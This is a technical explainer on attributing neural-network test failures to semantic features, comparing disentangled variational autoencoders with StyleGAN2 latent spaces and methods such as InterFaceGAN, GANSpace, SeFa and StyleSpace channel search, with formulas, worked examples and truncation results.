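# Attributing neural network test failures to semantic features through disentangled and style-based latent spaces

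## What it means to attribute a failure to a feature

Testing an image-recognition network means finding images for which the trained network gives a wrong output. Testers can collect photographs or distort the ones they have. Newer test generators use generative models, networks that turn a list of numbers into a realistic image, so testers can change the image by changing the numbers. If one number happens to control only the thickness of a pen stroke, a tester can vary it, record the network's outputs, and report that the network fails on thin strokes, which is more specific than presenting a set of failing images.

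The system under test is the network whose failures the tester wants to explain, and the generator is the generative model that makes the images. The generator's latent space is the set of lists of numbers it accepts as input. A latent direction is one coordinate of that space, or a combination of coordinates, along which the tester changes an image. A feature is any property of an image that a person can name, such as stroke thickness or lighting. Machine-learning papers often call a feature a "generative factor" (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023, *Input Distribution Coverage*).

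### A seven with a thin stroke

Suppose a classifier is trained on MNIST, the standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A generator produces a seven with a very thin stroke, and the classifier labels it "1". To count this as a failure, the tester needs a rule, which software engineers call an oracle. The simplest oracle compares the classifier's output with the correct label.

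Suppose a classifier misreads a 7 drawn with a thin stroke. Saying "it failed because the stroke was thin" makes a claim about a second image, which shows the same 7 with the same slant and proportions but a thicker stroke. The claim is that the correct label of the second image would still be 7, and that the classifier would have answered 7. The thin-stroked image is called the seed image because the tester makes variants from it, and the thicker 7 is one of those variants.

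For digits, a tester can make the second image without a neural network. *Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2018) measures stroke thickness directly. It enlarges the image, turns it into pure black and white, and computes the distance from each pixel inside the digit to the nearest edge. It then finds the skeleton, the line running down the middle of the stroke, and doubles the average of these distances along the skeleton to get the thickness. Removing pixels from the edge of the stroke thins a digit by about 70%, and adding pixels thickens it by about 100%. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) extended the method so that a user can set an absolute thickness. With this tool, a tester can thicken the failing seven in small steps and see whether and where the answer changes.

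Even in this easy case, "only the thickness changed" is slightly false, because adding pixels all round a stroke also makes the whole digit a little wider and taller. Anyone making the claim has to allow small side effects and decide how small they must be.

A tester might instead sort a test set by thickness and find more errors among the thin digits. This supports a different and weaker claim, because thin strokes may accompany something else that causes the errors. Thickness in MNIST varies partly with the pen and the force of the hand, but also, as Castro and colleagues note, because the dataset's creators rescaled the original images by different factors. A digit that was written large and then shrunk could have both a thin stroke and lost detail, and the lost detail could be causing the errors.

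*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a feature correlates with the class but has no effect on the classifier's prediction. Each image holds one bar, horizontal or vertical, red or green, and the classifier has to identify the bar's orientation. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The classifier nevertheless learned to ignore colour. Changing only a bar's colour left the prediction the same, so the measured effect of colour was zero. TCAV, an explanation method that relies on correlation, still gave colour an importance score of 1.0.

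Their measure, the causal concept effect, is an average over images. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), and a classifier f,

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)].

The *do* notation comes from the study of causation and means that someone sets C to a value, rather than selecting images in which C already has that value. The sentence about the thin seven describes an effect on a single image, which neither implies the average effect nor follows from it. If thinning lowers the classifier's score on sevens and raises it by as much on eights, the average effect is zero even though thickness matters for every image. A report about one failing image doesn't show how often the same thing happens.

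Goyal and colleagues also state that the definition assumes one can change a concept without changing any others. This assumption fails when, for example, two concepts are mutually exclusive.

Erosion and dilation can edit strokes, but no comparable routine can add eyeglasses to a face or move the sun. A generator has to make these changes, and it may change correlated features at the same time. Goyal and colleagues used a generator that takes the concept as an extra input, and they warn that such a model can learn the correlations in its training data and draw cars when the user asks only for bicycles. The edit then appears to intervene only on bicycles when it also intervenes on cars. The value of an attribution therefore depends heavily on how the generator arranges its latent space, and most attempts to arrange it well have used one of two families of generator.

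### The variational autoencoder and the weight β

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent coordinate. These define a distribution over plausible codes z for the image. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from a code drawn from this distribution. After training, the decoder serves as the generator.

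Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added one adjustable number, β, to the training objective. Training looks for the networks that make this quantity as large as possible:

L = E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures reconstruction by how probable the original image x is under the decoder when z is drawn from the encoder's cloud q(z | x). The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's cloud lies from a fixed prior distribution p(z). In this prior, each coordinate independently follows a standard normal distribution. With β = 1, the formula is the objective of the original variational autoencoder.

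For a single coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which equals zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A coordinate with those values for every image carries no information about the image. Any coordinate that does carry information therefore incurs a penalty, and β sets the weight of that penalty.

A decomposition in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows why raising β should make the coordinates independent. Averaged over the dataset, the penalty that β multiplies is the sum of three terms: the information that the code carries about the image; the total correlation, KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ)), which measures how far the coordinates are from being independent and is zero only if they are; and a term for how far each coordinate's own distribution departs from the prior. Raising β above 1 penalizes all three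 more heavily, so it discourages dependence between coordinates but also discourages the code from carrying useful information. Putting the extra weight on the total correlation alone gave a better trade-off in the paper's experiments. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) likewise adds a separate penalty for dependence instead of relying on β alone.

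A tester needs more than independent coordinates. Higgins and colleagues warn that such coordinates may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. For example, if a round cloud of points has thickness along one axis and slant along the other, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates that are just as independent, but each mixes thickness with slant.

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) offer a hypothesis about why training tends to settle on the useful axes. Some features help reconstruction more than others, so when the code can carry little information, it helps to encode those features more precisely. The encoder can set its precision only coordinate by coordinate, because its cloud is aligned with the axes. Giving each feature its own coordinate is therefore an efficient use of the limited information. To see the effect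 of the limit, they trained a simplified model on dSprites, a set of artificial images of white shapes on black, and gradually raised the amount of information allowed. At 3.1 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.4 bits) the model reproduced only the position of the shape. Scale had appeared by 7.3 nats, the type of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. In another test, each image held a single blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary variational autoencoder spread these two features over four coordinates, while one with β = 150 used two.

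Images of blobs and sprites are very different from images of faces. A high β also blurs the reconstructions, because it limits how much information the latent code can hold and fine detail is lost. This is a problem when the feature being studied is a thin stroke.

Researchers use a latent traversal to see what a coordinate does. They encode a seed image, move one coordinate from, say, −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and decode each step. Dola and colleagues show such a picture for a model of dSprites with six coordinates. Five rows show changes in horizontal position, vertical position, scale, rotation and shape. The sixth row doesn't change. Its coordinate's divergence from the prior is 0.0014, so it encodes nothing and a tester can ignore it. But dSprites images, by design, vary only in those five features. Dola and colleagues write that for an ordinary dataset, no method could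 accurately count or identify the features in a latent space.

### StyleGAN2, from noise to style channels

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, chose StyleGAN2 for their test generator, Detect, partly because variational autoencoders tend to produce low-fidelity images. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator trains against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced StyleGAN2's predecessor in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*.

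An image begins as z, a list of 512 random numbers. Older GANs fed z straight into the first layer of the image-making network. StyleGAN first passes z through a separate eight-layer mapping network, which outputs another list of 512 numbers, w. Each layer of the image-making network uses its own learned linear transformation plus an offset to convert w into style parameters s. Each style parameter belongs to one channel of one layer, where a channel is one of the many parallel grids of values the layer uses to build the picture. In StyleGAN2, the parameter rescales the weights that process its channel, which strengthens or weakens the channel's contribution.

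*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) named the space of all style parameters StyleSpace, or S.

| Space | What a point in it is | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Z | the random input | 512 |
| W | the output of the mapping network, shared by all layers | 512 |
| W+ | a separate w for each of 18 layers | 9,216 |
| S | one style parameter per channel | 9,088 |

Of the 9,088 style channels, 6,048 act on the internal feature maps from which the network builds the image. The other 3,040 act where the network converts those maps into red, green and blue, and Wu and colleagues found that these channels change colour without altering shape.

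Mapping z to w can reduce entanglement. The density of points in Z is fixed in advance, yet sampling from it has to reproduce the mix of features in the training data. If the training faces include no men with long hair, no region of Z may produce one, so the map from Z to features has to bend around the gap. Karras and colleagues argue that this makes some entanglement in Z unavoidable. The density of W is not fixed, so the mapping network can straighten the bends. Edits in S are more precise still, because changing one style channel affects only that channel, while changing one coordinate of w affects the style parameters of whole layers through the linear transformations.

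Earlier layers control coarse features of the image, and later layers control finer ones. Karras and colleagues showed this by copying some of the styles of one generated face into another. Styles from the coarse layers, at resolutions of 4 to 8 pixels, transferred pose, face shape, general hair style and eyeglasses. Styles from the middle layers, at 16 to 32 pixels, transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. Styles from layers at 64 pixels and above transferred mainly the colour scheme and fine texture. A tester looking for an eyeglasses direction can therefore start with the coarse layers.

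StyleGAN also adds random noise at every layer, separately from the styles. This noise controls details such as where individual hairs fall, so a tester who wants two images to differ only in one style channel must use the same noise for both, or the hair will change too.

Most testers also apply truncation. Generators draw unusual images badly, because the training data hold few examples of them. Truncation pulls each w towards the average, w̄:

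w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ below 1.

Truncation turns every face into the same average face at ψ = 0 and changes nothing at ψ = 1. Chen and colleagues used 0.7 for faces and dogs and 0.5 for cars, which makes the images cleaner but less varied. This matters for testing because truncation removes unusual faces, and the system under test may also have been trained on few of them.

### One direction, one feature

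Here, a latent space is disentangled if each direction changes at most one feature, and complete if each feature depends on at most one direction. Wu and colleagues measured both properties and found that S scored higher than Z, W and W+ on each.

Disentanglement and completeness protect a tester from different mistakes. If one direction changes both thickness and slant, a tester may blame thin strokes for a failure that the slant caused, which disentanglement rules out. Completeness guards against missing a failure because two directions each control part of the range of thickness. A tester who sees no failure along one of them may clear the classifier without having tried the thinnest strokes, which lie along the other. Disentanglement matters more for explaining a failure already found, but a tester needs both properties to say that a feature causes no trouble.

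### Relevant, irrelevant and spurious features

A feature can change the output without causing a failure. For example, a digit classifier should change its answer when a seven turns into a one. Chen and colleagues therefore sort features by how they affect the correct label. Let x and x′ be two images that differ only in a feature φ.

A feature is task-relevant if at least one such pair exists with label(x) ≠ label(x′). For example, the presence of glasses is task-relevant for an eyeglasses classifier, and the gap on the left side of a 3 is task-relevant for a digit classifier because closing it makes an 8.

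A feature is task-irrelevant if label(x) = label(x′) for every such pair. For example, changing eyebrow height doesn't change whether a person is wearing glasses, and slanting a 4 to the right doesn't change which digit it is.

A task-irrelevant feature is spurious if it nevertheless moves the model's output, that is, if some pair exists with

|Fₜ(x′) − Fₜ(x)| > τ.

Fₜ is the logit (the raw score before conversion to probabilities) for the correct class t, and τ is a threshold that the tester picks. In one of their examples, changes to the eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight lowered a glasses classifier's confidence and, in some images, produced a wrong answer. A feature's relevance depends only on the task, while whether it is spurious depends on the system under test and can differ between two classifiers for the same task.

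Under these definitions, a feature is irrelevant only if *every* change in it leaves the label unchanged. Stroke thickness, the feature at issue in the thin seven, is therefore strictly a relevant feature of digits, since a stroke disappears if it gets thin enough and the loop of a 9 fills in if the stroke gets thick enough. Thickness is irrelevant only within the range in which people still read the digit correctly, so a report that calls it irrelevant has to state that range.

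The definition of a spurious feature is much easier to meet. One pair of images is enough, and the classifier's answer need not be wrong. Chen and colleagues set the threshold τ at 40% of the size of the original logit. Suppose a classifier answers "glasses" whenever its logit is positive. If raising the eyebrows moves the logit from 5.0 to 2.9, the change of 2.1 exceeds the threshold of 2.0, so eyebrow height counts as spurious even though the classifier still gives the right answer. It is fair to conclude from this result that the model relies partly on eyebrows, but not that it failed because of them, since that would require the answer to flip.

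The method uses different oracles for irrelevant and relevant features. Changing an irrelevant feature should not change the output much, so the first oracle detects a large shift in the logit. Changing a relevant feature is expected to shift the logit, so the second oracle detects a change in the predicted class, and the tester then checks whether the new prediction matches the new image.

### What every attribution needs

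A failure can be attributed to a feature only if the latent direction changes that feature alone and the tester still knows the correct label after the change.

No generator meets the condition about directions perfectly, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge this for S. When an edit makes a clear task-relevant change along with small incidental ones, they count the feature as relevant and disregard the incidental changes. Under this rule, a channel that removes a pair of glasses and slightly reshapes the eyebrows counts as a glasses channel. The rule is sensible up to a point, since it stops them from reporting a change in the glasses themselves as a spurious influence. But their own examples show that eyebrows can affect a glasses classifier's output. Some of the effect they attribute to the glasses may therefore come from the eyebrows, and the rule provides no way to tell how much.

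The condition about labels is easy to overlook because ordinary test sets are already labelled, whereas a face that StyleGAN2 generates from random noise is not. Once someone has labelled the seed image, its variants can keep that label as long as the tester changes only irrelevant features. If the tester changes a relevant feature, someone has to check the label again. Detect does this check with a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images in words, but the model can also make mistakes.

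A direction that changes more than the intended feature can also make the label wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose the direction that thins the stroke of the seven also shortens its top bar. If the image is moved far enough in that direction, it no longer shows a seven, and a classifier that outputs "1" is correct.

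## Choosing a generator and finding the directions that control features

To find a latent direction that controls stroke thickness, a tester can train an autoencoder whose objective encourages each coordinate to control a separate feature, or search the latent space of a pretrained GAN. The autoencoder leaves only a few coordinates to check, but its images are much worse than the GAN's. The GAN has thousands of candidate directions, and most of the methods below are ways to search them.

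### Autoencoders that penalise total correlation

The β-VAE discourages dependence between coordinates with a penalty that also strips information out of the code. Two methods from 2018, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, put the extra penalty on dependence alone. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, that is, the average of the encoder's clouds for all the images. In symbols, the three parts of the β-VAE's average penalty are:

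average KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ)) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

Here I(x; z) is the information in the code, the middle term is the total correlation (TC), and the last is the departure from the prior. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, keep the ordinary autoencoder objective and subtract an extra multiple of the total correlation. This is FactorVAE:

L = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − γ · TC.

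For β-TCVAE, Chen and colleagues, in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, give each of the three parts its own weight and raise only the weight on the total correlation:

L = E[log p(x | z)] − I(x; z) − β · TC − Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

Substituting the decomposition into the FactorVAE formula shows that the two objectives are identical when γ = β − 1. The methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which is hard to compute because q(z) depends on every image in the dataset.

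Kim and Mnih train a small extra network to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. To make the shuffled codes, they permute each coordinate's values separately across a batch of images, so one image's thickness may be paired with another's slant. This removes any dependence between coordinates but leaves each coordinate's distribution unchanged. If D(z) is the network's estimate of the probability that z is a real code, the average of log[D(z) / (1 − D(z))] over real codes approximates the total correlation. When the network can't distinguish the two kinds of code, D is ½ everywhere and the estimate is zero. In their tests, the estimate stayed below the true value throughout, but the true value still fell during training, as intended. Chen and colleagues estimate q(z) from the current batch without a second network, using weights that account for all the images outside the batch. Their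 estimate is also biased, but it adds no settings to tune.

A low total correlation doesn't guarantee useful coordinates. If the encoder outputs the prior for every image, the total correlation is zero but the code contains no information about the image, so any comparison must also consider reconstruction quality. At about the same reconstruction error on dSprites, FactorVAE averaged 0.82 on Kim and Mnih's disentanglement score, whose maximum is 1, against 0.73 for β-VAE. Neither method reliably gave shape its own coordinate. Kim and Mnih attribute this partly to shape having three discrete values while the coordinates are continuous.

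How well a model separates features also depends a good deal on its random starting point. Chen and colleagues trained β-TCVAE many times from different starting points, and the better half of the runs scored relatively high, but the rest could still score poorly. Good runs were less likely when the features in the training data were unevenly distributed or correlated, even in a toy set of faces that varied only in pose. A tester should therefore train several models and choose among them, though choosing is hard without a way to measure the features. For digits, the tester can compute stroke thickness with the Morpho-MNIST routine and keep the model in which a single coordinate tracks it best.

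### What StyleGAN2 offers instead

| | FactorVAE and β-TCVAE | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 64 × 64 pixels in Kim and Mnih's experiments | up to 1024 × 1024 |
| Latent size | about 10 coordinates | 512 in W, 9,088 in S |
| Training images | 86,366 (chairs) to 737,280 (sprites) | 70,000 for the usual face model |
| Encoding a real image | one pass through the built-in encoder | a separate search for a matching code |

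Image quality usually determines which generator to use. A face classifier built for sharp photographs may fail on a blurred 64-pixel reconstruction because of the blur, which is a weakness of the generator. An autoencoder is a reasonable choice for handwritten digits, which are only 28 pixels wide, and the tester then has only ten coordinates to inspect instead of thousands.

StyleGAN2 doesn't need more images than an autoencoder, but it takes far more computing to train, so most people who study it download a trained model and inherit the limits and correlations of its training set. The usual face model was trained on FFHQ, a collection of portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The collectors aligned every face to the same position in the frame, so *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) found directions that rotate the head but none that shift it sideways. A tester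 therefore can't use this generator to find out whether a classifier fails on off-centre faces. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that smiling and gender are correlated in FFHQ but almost unrelated in CelebA-HQ, another set of face photographs, so a smile direction from an FFHQ model may also change gender when one from a CelebA-HQ model doesn't.

### How much to truncate

A tester who uses StyleGAN2 also has to choose ψ, the factor by which truncation pulls each code towards the average. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) measured how this choice affects testing. They used StyleGAN2 models that take the desired class as an extra input, for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The systems under test were a small network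 for the two greyscale datasets and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, for CIFAR-10.

For each random seed, they drew an image of the source class at a given ψ. They then mixed in the latent code of a rival class and ran a binary search for the smallest amount of mixing that changed the classifier's prediction, accepting only images that stayed close to the starting one. For each setting, two assessors looked at 25 of the resulting images. The assessors saw only the image and its source class, and judged whether it was a valid example of that class. If they judged it valid, the classifier's changed prediction was a failure.

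| Dataset | Truncation | Seeds tried | Failures confirmed, out of 25 images | Failures per 100 seeds | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 504 | 11 | 2.2 | 0.194 |
| | ψ = 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 4.4 | 0.152 |
| | ψ = 0.5 | 448 | 17 | 3.8 | 0.143 |
| | adaptive | 161 | 15 | 9.3 | 0.252 |
| Fashion-MNIST | none | 431 | 23 | 5.3 | 0.240 |
| | ψ = 0.6 | 392 | 24 | 6.1 | 0.166 |
| | ψ = 0.5 | 526 | 25 | 4.8 | 0.170 |
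| | adaptive | 169 | 22 | 13.0 | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 275 | 13 | 4.7 | 0.424 |
| | ψ = 0.6 | 158 | 17 | 10.8 | 0.383 |
| | ψ = 0.5 | 118 | 16 | 13.6 | 0.338 |
| | adaptive | 255 | 13 | 5.1 | 0.421 |

Going from no truncation to ψ = 0.5 lowered diversity, measured as the average perceptual distance between the accepted images, by 26% on MNIST, 29% on Fashion-MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10. Failures per 100 seeds went up on MNIST and almost tripled on CIFAR-10, but rose and fell with no clear trend on Fashion-MNIST. The increase on MNIST came mainly from the assessors accepting 17 of the 25 images found instead of 11, since the search needed nearly as many seeds as before. The increase on CIFAR-10 came mainly from the search needing fewer than half as many seeds, since the assessors accepted only three more images.

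The adaptive setting lowers ψ separately for each seed, and only until the image becomes acceptable. On MNIST, this setting found failures with about a third of the seeds and produced the most varied images of any setting. On CIFAR-10, it made almost no difference.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering the truncation parameter ψ without mixing until the classifier's prediction changed. This produced 27 failures per 100 seeds on Fashion-MNIST, twice the best result with mixing, but only 3.8 on MNIST and 6.0 on CIFAR-10, less than half the best results with mixing. Their abstract calls mixing the better technique, while their comparison calls truncation alone more efficient, but which one found more failures depended on the dataset.

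These samples are small, so one image out of 25 moves an acceptance rate by four percentage points. A high yield per seed also doesn't mean that the failures are of many different kinds. There are two reasons to truncate mildly when attributing failures to features. Truncation moves all features towards their averages together, so a failure that appears when ψ drops can't be attributed to any one feature. It also removes rare features, which the search for directions needs examples of. Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces partly because so few of them wore glasses.

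### Starting from a real photograph

A tester may want to edit a photograph on which the system under test has already failed. An autoencoder's encoder supplies the photograph's code directly. With StyleGAN2, the tester has to find a code whose image matches the photograph, a step called inversion. The usual method is to start from some code, then repeatedly compare its image with the photograph and adjust the code to reduce the difference, a few thousand times in all.

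Wu and colleagues searched three of StyleGAN2's latent spaces for codes that reproduce a photograph, and found a trade-off between accuracy and editability. Searching in S gave the closest reconstructions, followed by W+ and then W, but edits looked most natural in W and least natural in S. Their explanation is that a search over the 9,088 values in S can settle on combinations that the generator never produces from its own random input. These combinations reproduce the photograph well but lie outside the region where the style channels behave normally, so changing a channel creates artefacts.

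Either code can lead to a wrong attribution. With an S code, an artefact may cause a failure that the tester attributes to glasses. The reconstruction from a W code may lack the detail that made the classifier fail. The tester can detect this loss by running the classifier on the unedited reconstruction and checking whether its output differs from its output on the photograph.

As a compromise, Wu and colleagues trained an encoder that maps photographs into S, then adjusted its output for only 50 iterations. This short adjustment removed the compression artefacts left by the encoder, and editing the resulting codes produced no artefacts either. Because their computing resources were limited, they trained the encoder on images of 128 × 128 pixels. When the tester doesn't need a particular photograph, starting from a generated image is simpler because its code is known exactly.

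### One coordinate at a time

With an autoencoder, finding directions means running a latent traversal on every coordinate. For each image and coordinate, *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* measures how much each output value varies along the traversal. Averaging over many images gives a table of how strongly each output responds to each coordinate. Centring the traversal range on the image's code works better than using a fixed range around zero, which can miss the region where the code lies. For pictures, the outputs are pixels, so the table shows where in the image a coordinate acts, but a person still has to look at the images to say what it does there.

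Kim and Mnih warn that inspecting images by eye is slow and subjective, and that doing it properly means checking many seed images and several training runs. Separate runs also put the same feature in different coordinates. Coordinate 4 may control slant in one model and thickness in the next, so a tester who retrains an autoencoder has to work out the coordinates again. The channels of a downloaded StyleGAN2 keep their numbers, so anyone with the same face model can look up channel 286 of level 11 and see that it acts on the hair.

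StyleGAN2 has 6,048 style channels that can alter shape, which is too many to traverse and inspect by eye, and a single coordinate of W usually changes several features at once. Searching the model therefore requires a way to narrow the candidates.

### A boundary between labelled images

InterFaceGAN begins with a feature that the tester has chosen, such as eyeglasses, and looks for the direction that produces it. The steps are:

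1. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes and keep the codes.
2. Score every face for eyeglasses with an attribute classifier, a network trained on labelled photographs to recognise such features.
3. Keep the 10,000 highest-scoring and the 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, because the attribute classifier is least reliable on the cases in between.
4. Fit a linear support vector machine to 70% of the kept codes. This finds the flat boundary, or hyperplane, that best separates codes with glasses from codes without. Use the other 30% to check it.
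5. Take the unit vector n at right angles to the boundary. Moving a code to z + αn pushes the face towards wearing glasses, and a negative α pushes it away.

This works only if a flat boundary separates the two groups. In PGGAN, an older generator, the boundaries for five features correctly classified more than 95% of the held-out extreme faces and more than 75% of the 480,000 faces set aside in step 3. Large steps can move a face so far from the boundary that it no longer looks like the same person.

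Older people in the training photographs wear glasses more often, so the glasses direction tends to age the face as well. Shen and colleagues remove the second feature by projection. If n₁ is the direction for glasses and n₂ the direction for age, the corrected direction is

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂) n₂.

Suppose that, in two dimensions, n₁ = (0.8, 0.6), n₂ = (0, 1), and age depends only on the second coordinate. Then n₁ᵀn₂ = 0.6, and subtracting 0.6 × (0, 1) from n₁ leaves (0.8, 0). A step along this corrected direction doesn't change the second coordinate, so age stays the same.

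The correction relies on the assumption that each feature's score is proportional to the code's signed distance from that feature's boundary. In Z the assumption held well enough for projection to separate glasses from age. In W the directions for the five features were already almost at right angles, so projection hardly changed them, yet making a face older still tended to add glasses. This couldn't happen if the scores were linear, so the scores in W must vary non-linearly, which a flat boundary can't capture. Shen and colleagues suggest that a non-linear classifier might do better there.

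### Directions without labels

Härkönen and colleagues start with no feature in mind. They draw many random codes z, pass them through the mapping network to get the corresponding w's, and compute the principal components of the w's. The first component is the direction along which the w's vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. An image changes when the tester adds a multiple of a component vₖ to its code:

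w′ = w + xₖvₖ.

In the models examined, large changes of viewpoint and geometry all fell within the first 20 components, and the first 100 were enough to describe an image's overall appearance. Early components tend to mix features. In the face model, one component both turned the head and changed apparent gender, but applying the change only to the first three layers left a fairly pure rotation. Another component altered lighting along with age and hairstyle, and keeping the change out of the first five layers also made it a cleaner lighting control.

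Restricting an edit to certain layers doesn't always isolate one feature. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, while making it more family-like put it in woods or on city streets, probably because photographers in the car trade choose such backgrounds. If a classifier fails on the sportier cars, the cause may therefore be the open road. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, judged many of these edits highly entangled and got better separation from independent component analysis, which looks for coordinates that are statistically independent instead of merely uncorrelated.

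Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, don't sample any codes. Their method, SeFa, uses only the weights of the style layers. A style layer turns w into style parameters by computing Aw + b, where A is a matrix that the generator learned in training. Moving w by αn therefore adds αAn to the style parameters, whatever the starting image. If An is zero the image can't change, so Shen and Zhou look for the unit vectors n that make ‖An‖² as large as possible. At a maximum, n satisfies

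AᵀA n = λn,

which means that n is an eigenvector of AᵀA, and ‖An‖² then equals its eigenvalue λ. The directions with the largest eigenvalues are the ones that move the style parameters furthest. To treat several layers together, they stack the layers' matrices into one. The calculation takes less than a second. *OptGAN* (2022) includes an argument that SeFa is approximately a principal component analysis of the generator's weights, where GANSpace applies the same analysis to its latent codes.

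Ten annotators looked at the top 50 SeFa directions for each group of layers. In the earliest layers of the car model, they counted ten directions that obviously changed the picture and ten with a clear meaning. For street scenes, both counts were nine. A tester should therefore expect many directions to do nothing of interest.

GANSpace and SeFa both rank directions by the size of the change they produce, which is a bigger weakness for testing than for photo editing. A classifier can depend heavily on a feature that changes few pixels, and this ranking puts such features near the bottom. For example, Shen and Zhou found no direction for eyeglasses in PGGAN. They explain that glasses are too small a variation to score well on ‖An‖².

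One remedy is to measure change within a chosen region of the image. In *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) use a face parser, a network that marks which pixels belong to which part of the face. They find directions that change the pixels in the mouth region, then select those that leave everything outside it almost unchanged. Without the second step, a mouth edit could also alter the colour of the face. They apply the same method to shape, using a network that locates facial landmarks. One direction that reshaped the outline of the face also opened the mouth until they required the other landmarks to stay in place.

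### Finding single style channels

Every direction so far changes many style channels together. Wu and colleagues look for single channels, and they do it in two ways.

To find channels that act on one part of the image, they generate 1,000 images and compute, for each channel, how strongly every spot in the image responds to a small change in that channel. They do this on a coarse grid of 32 × 32 cells. A segmentation network, which works like the face parser, divides the same grid into hair, mouth, clothes and so on. To compare a channel with a region such as the mouth, they keep only its most responsive cells, as many as the mouth has, and compute

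overlap = (cells that are both responsive and in the region) / (cells in the region)².

Squaring the denominator favours small regions. A perfect match scores 0.1 for a region of 10 cells and 0.01 for a region of 100 cells. Wu and colleagues call a channel locally active if one region has the highest overlap in most of the images and the next most frequent top region has it in no more than half as many.

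In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels passed, about a third of them for clothes and a fifth for hair. The car model had 913 passing channels and the bedroom model had 421. Some channels control fine details. For example, separate channels control whether an ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring. For each part of the face, Wu and colleagues judged between four and ten of the ten most localised channels to be meaningful. The method can't find features that affect the whole picture, such as the colour of the light, because no single region contains them.

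Their other method looks for the channels behind a given feature, using a few images that show it. For each example image and each channel, they subtract the channel's average over generated images in general and divide by its standard deviation. The result, δ, says how unusual the channel's value is in that image. They then take the mean and the standard deviation of δ over the examples and compute

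θ = |mean of δ| / standard deviation of δ.

A channel scores high if its value is unusual in the examples and unusual by about the same amount in all of them. Suppose a tester collects four faces with grey hair and looks at two invented channels:

| Channel | Mean and s.d. over all images | Values in the four examples | δ | Mean of δ | S.d. of δ | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 and 0.2 | 1.3, 1.5, 1.3, 1.5 | 1.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
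| B | 10 and 2 | 11, 19, 11, 19 | 0.5, 4.5, 0.5, 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Channel B has the larger average shift, but nine-tenths of it comes from two of the four faces. Perhaps B controls glasses and two of the people happen to wear them. Channel A shifts in every face, so it gets the higher score and is the better candidate for grey hair.

Wu and colleagues tested the score on 26 facial features with 1,000 examples of each, and checked the 30 top-ranked channels by eye. They found at least one channel that controlled the feature in 16 cases, and in 14 of those the top-ranked channel did so. For the other ten features, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", they found no single channel that controlled the feature. A tester who wants to vary age therefore has to use a direction that combines several channels.

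The score still worked with far fewer examples. With 20 examples, and counting only channels that were locally active in the right part of the face, it ranked a correct channel in the top five more than 92% of the time. This check covered only three features (sideburns, smiling and grey hair), so the paper's figure of 10 to 30 examples is well supported for features as distinct as these but less certain for others.

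InterFaceGAN needs about 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative examples for the same purpose. An attribute classifier provides them, which avoids labelling 20,000 faces by hand, but Shen and Zhou point out that classifiers for hairstyle or brightness are hard to come by. Negative examples are also hard to assemble, because the negatives for blond hair ought to include every other hair colour. For a feature that no existing classifier recognises, such as a tinted visor or a cracked lens cover, a tester can realistically collect 20 pictures and use the exemplar score.

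None of these methods uses the system under test. They produce a list of features the generator can vary, some of which will not affect the classifier's output. StylEx, in contrast, trains StyleGAN together with the classifier it is meant to explain.

### Naming a direction

GANSpace and SeFa produce numbered directions, so a tester has to decide that component 4, for example, controls lighting before attributing a failure to lighting. Methods that start from a chosen feature name the direction after that feature, but the direction may control something else, so the tester still has to check it.

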